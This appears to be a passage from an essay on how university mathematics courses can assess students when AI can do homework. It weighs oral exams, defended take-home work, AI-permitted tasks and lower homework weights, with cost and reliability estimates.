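| The same discussion with a random quarter of the class | 12.5 a week |
| Five-minute oral quiz for every student | 17 a week |
| Marking every weekly problem set, at ten minutes each | 33 a week |

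Examining a random quarter of the class each week would take less time than marking everyone's homework. A student who outsources all twelve problem sets in a term would have about a 97 percent chance of having to explain at least one, which may well deter outsourcing.

Panos Ipeirotis, a business professor at New York University, has cut the cost further by having an AI conduct the oral exam. *‘You won’t be able to AI your way through an oral exam’* (Gecker, 2026) describes how students log in from home and answer detailed questions about their group project from an AI with a cloned human voice, which gives hints when they stumble. Ipeirotis then grades the exams with AI's help. One student found the pauses awkward and was confused when the AI asked several questions at once. A bigger problem is that nobody is in the room with the students, so they could have a second AI suggest the answers,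 which is much the same weakness Borcherds complained about in online exams.

### Reliability and nerves

Two problems are a small sample of a term's mathematics. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result about tests, shows how much this could matter. If students' scores on any two questions correlate at r, their totals on two similar exams with n questions each should correlate at

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

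Suppose r is 0.3. Nine written questions then give a correlation of 0.79, which is fairly good, but two give only 0.46.

Pemantle argues that the flexibility of an oral exam more than makes up for its small number of problems. He can correct a student who has misread a question, and replace a bad question before it spoils the exam for everyone. Two oral questions would need an r of about 0.66 to match nine written ones. That isn't absurd, because every follow-up is a small extra question, but Pemantle gives no figures to test it.

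He also lets any student retake the exam. Fewer than 10 percent do, and in one semester 3 out of 40 did. Retakes give students a second chance after a bad day, but only if they ask for one.

An oral exam can introduce bias because the examiner always knows who is speaking. Graders can mark written scripts without seeing names, and one person can mark the same question for the whole class. With several oral examiners, a student's score may depend on who asks the questions. A shared scoring guide and a few joint sessions at the start would help, but they would take more staff time.

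Many students dread oral exams, at least beforehand. Instructors at Cornell describe students who were nervous at first but came to like the format, and so does American University's *Getting Back to the Basics* (2026). This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it comes largely from instructors who chose oral exams, and students may not complain to the person who grades them. Anonymous surveys can get few replies. In Faculty Focus's *What I Learned from Giving 71 Oral Exams in 12 Days*, an instructor asked for anonymous feedback after submitting the grades and got 13 replies.

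Practice probably helps with oral exams. An instructor writing for Inside Higher Ed gave students in an online algorithms course two mock orals, then let them choose between a 30-minute oral final and a three-hour written one. The choice accommodates nervous students but makes grades harder to compare. The course had only 21 students that summer, compared with more than 200 in the spring. At Cornell, biomedical engineering professor Chris Schaffer lets students who struggle because of nerves try again, according to California Insider's *How Old-School Testing Is Helping Stop Modern-Day Cheating*.

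Students with disabilities still need accommodations even if they get second tries. An oral exam may suit a student with dyslexia far better than a written one, but it may be much worse for a student who stammers or has trouble hearing. Extra time, the usual accommodation in written exams, helps less when a student has difficulty speaking to a stranger. A department that adopts oral exams would therefore need a written or partly written version ready. Timed written exams exclude people too, and Balasubramanya says she wonders how to balance accessibility with her duty to find out what students know.

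### Defending written work

Instructors can also grade a proof that takes days to find by having students write it at home and then explain it in an oral exam. On an American Mathematical Society blog, a mathematician describes replacing in-class written exams with a take-home exam and an oral exam in discrete mathematics, real analysis and geometry. The mathematician found that feedback was quicker and more useful and grading was more pleasant, but students were afraid at first and the exams were complicated to administer. The oral part matters much more now, given what happened with the take-home midterm at Brown.

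Schaffer has applied the same idea to problem sets. His 70 students hand in written solutions several times a semester and then answer questions about them for 20 minutes. He and his teaching assistants grade only the conversation. Each round takes about 23 hours, roughly twice as long as marking the same problem sets at ten minutes each.

In a real analysis course, the examiner could point to a line of a student's proof and ask why the interval has to be closed, or what goes wrong if the function isn't continuous. A student who can't explain the proof gets a low mark whoever wrote it, so nobody needs an AI detector or a disciplinary hearing. Honest students can still lose marks because they freeze, which is a reason to allow second tries.

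But students can have AI write a proof, study it carefully, and then defend it well. They will have learned something, probably more than someone who copied it without reading, but they won't have practiced finding a proof. The conversation tests understanding and only partly tests discovery. An examiner can test discovery better by asking what the student tried first and why it failed, though a chatbot can supply those answers too.

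A version that takes less staff time is to discuss homework in groups. In a Stanford management science and engineering course, homework counts for 10 percent of the grade and small-group discussions of it with a teaching assistant count for 15 percent, according to Stanford's *Grading and policies*. A 30-minute meeting with five students takes only six minutes of staff time per student, but a quiet student can let others do the talking.

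Denmark is about to try spoken defenses on a much larger scale. In August 2026, its education ministry announced that upper secondary students, typically 16 or older, must orally defend all exams they write at home. Orie reports in *Danish high schoolers will have to verbally defend written assignments* that the rule took effect immediately and includes about 9,000 students a year in a two-year program that requires a major written assignment. If each defense took 15 minutes, those students alone would require 2,250 examiner hours a year. The ministry was still working out the details with schools.

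Organizations representing school leaders, teachers and students welcomed the Danish measures. The teachers' association also wants students to prepare for oral exams without access to AI, since a student could otherwise have an AI do the work and then rehearse the AI's explanation of it. The rule is too new to have shown results. It covers major assignments, not weekly homework, and a mathematics department would find it harder to examine each student on twelve problem sets than a country would to examine each student on one large piece of work.

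### Homework that allows AI and asks for more

An instructor who can't keep AI out of homework could allow it and set tasks where it is less of a shortcut. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests that graduate courses have students criticize and repair mathematical text written by AI. In a simpler version from Northern Illinois University, students ask AI for a solution and identify at least two weaknesses in its explanation.

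In an analysis course, for example, an instructor could give students a false proof that the limit of a sequence of continuous functions is always continuous. Students would have to find the first false step, give a counterexample (such as the functions xⁿ on the interval from 0 to 1), and add a condition that makes the theorem true.

AI can also do the criticizing. A student can ask a chatbot what's wrong with the faulty proof, and for an example this well known, the answer will almost certainly be right. As AI improves, instructors will also have to plant more of the mistakes themselves. Such tasks may teach a lot, but marks for doing them at home have the same weakness as marks for ordinary homework.

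Hanumant Singh, who teaches graduate robotics at Northeastern University, lets students use AI on homework but gives an in-person quiz with each assignment and counts only the lower of the two grades. In Northeastern's *This robotics professor has a new strategy for AI era homework* (2026), one student says the rule forced him to ask whether he really understood his work. Another says the approach resembles how she used AI at an underwater robotics company.

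The lower-grade rule works differently depending on whether a course allows AI. If AI scores 98 on the homework, nearly every student who uses it will simply get their quiz grade. Suppose a student works without AI and scores 75 on the homework and 85 on the quiz. That student gets 75, while a classmate who has AI correct the homework and also scores 85 on the quiz gets 85. In Singh's course, the first student was free to use AI too. In a mathematics course that forbids it, the rule would bring back the penalty for honesty that Borcherds wanted to remove. (Singh's students also answer the quiz on their smartphones, which seems unwise in a course where the chatbot is on the same phone.)

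Some instructors have no practical way to supervise any of the assessment. *Gen AI in Proof-based Math Courses* (2025) describes three online proof courses at Indiana University East in which students could use AI for all assignments and assessments. Of the 268 students in the mathematics program, 190 studied part-time and 210 were older than traditional students. Many presumably have jobs or children and can't easily come to campus for an exam. Allowing AI in such a program at least treats everyone alike, but the marks then measure what a student can do with AI.

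VIVE, a Danish research center, evaluated a trial of an exam that allowed AI. Average grades were at least one grade point higher than in the subject's ordinary written and oral exams at the same institutions in 2023 and 2024, though the evaluators warn that several things could explain the difference. Teachers reported no trouble assessing the students, and interviewees said the format reduced the stress of suspected cheating. That relief matters because instructors at MIT said policing AI use was damaging their relationships with students.

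The MIT committee prefers assessments that combine work outside class with in-person contact. It recommends oral exams, semester-long portfolios, and take-home assignments followed by conversations in class. According to Higher Ed Dive, it also wants students to write by hand in class during the early stages of projects and to get feedback at each stage. A mathematics instructor could adapt this by giving students half an hour in class to start the week's hardest problem on paper and letting them finish it at home with whatever help they like. Graders would see at least one honest attempt, but not the days of work that follow.

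The committee admits that its plans would make assessment depend more on teaching assistants and class time, and it asks whether to limit class sizes. MIT can probably afford this more easily than most universities. It also leaves much of the choice to instructors. MIT's *AI use policy and resources for instructors* (2026) passes on the committee's recommendation that every class post a clear AI policy and give reasons for it.

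### Keeping a small credit for correct answers

Some courses still give credit for correct homework, and this is easier to defend than Borcherds's criticism suggests when homework counts for little of the grade. Under Stanford's policy for Math 51, a large introductory course, homework is meant to reinforce learning and prepare students for exams. Students may ask AI whether their work is correct or have it illustrate similar examples.

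If homework counts for 5 percent of the grade in the invented example, outsourcing it adds only 1.15 points to the course total. The student who counts the exam loss at half its value will do the work as long as avoiding the effort is worth less than about 5 points to them. That limit rises to 6.2 points if the 5 percent is given for completion, and falls to 0.6 if homework is graded for correctness and counts for 20 percent. Cutting the weight therefore removes most of the temptation to outsource, even if the instructor keeps marking for correctness.

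In exchange, students still have a small incentive to get the answer right. That incentive matters less in a course with weekly quizzes, which already reward right answers.

The unlimited attempts in the UC Riverside calculus course further reduce the temptation to use AI, because an honest student who persists can score nearly as high as AI. The course also reuses its quiz questions on the final exam, which counts for half the grade, so working out the answers helps students on both. In a proof course, though, a grader would have to read every new attempt.
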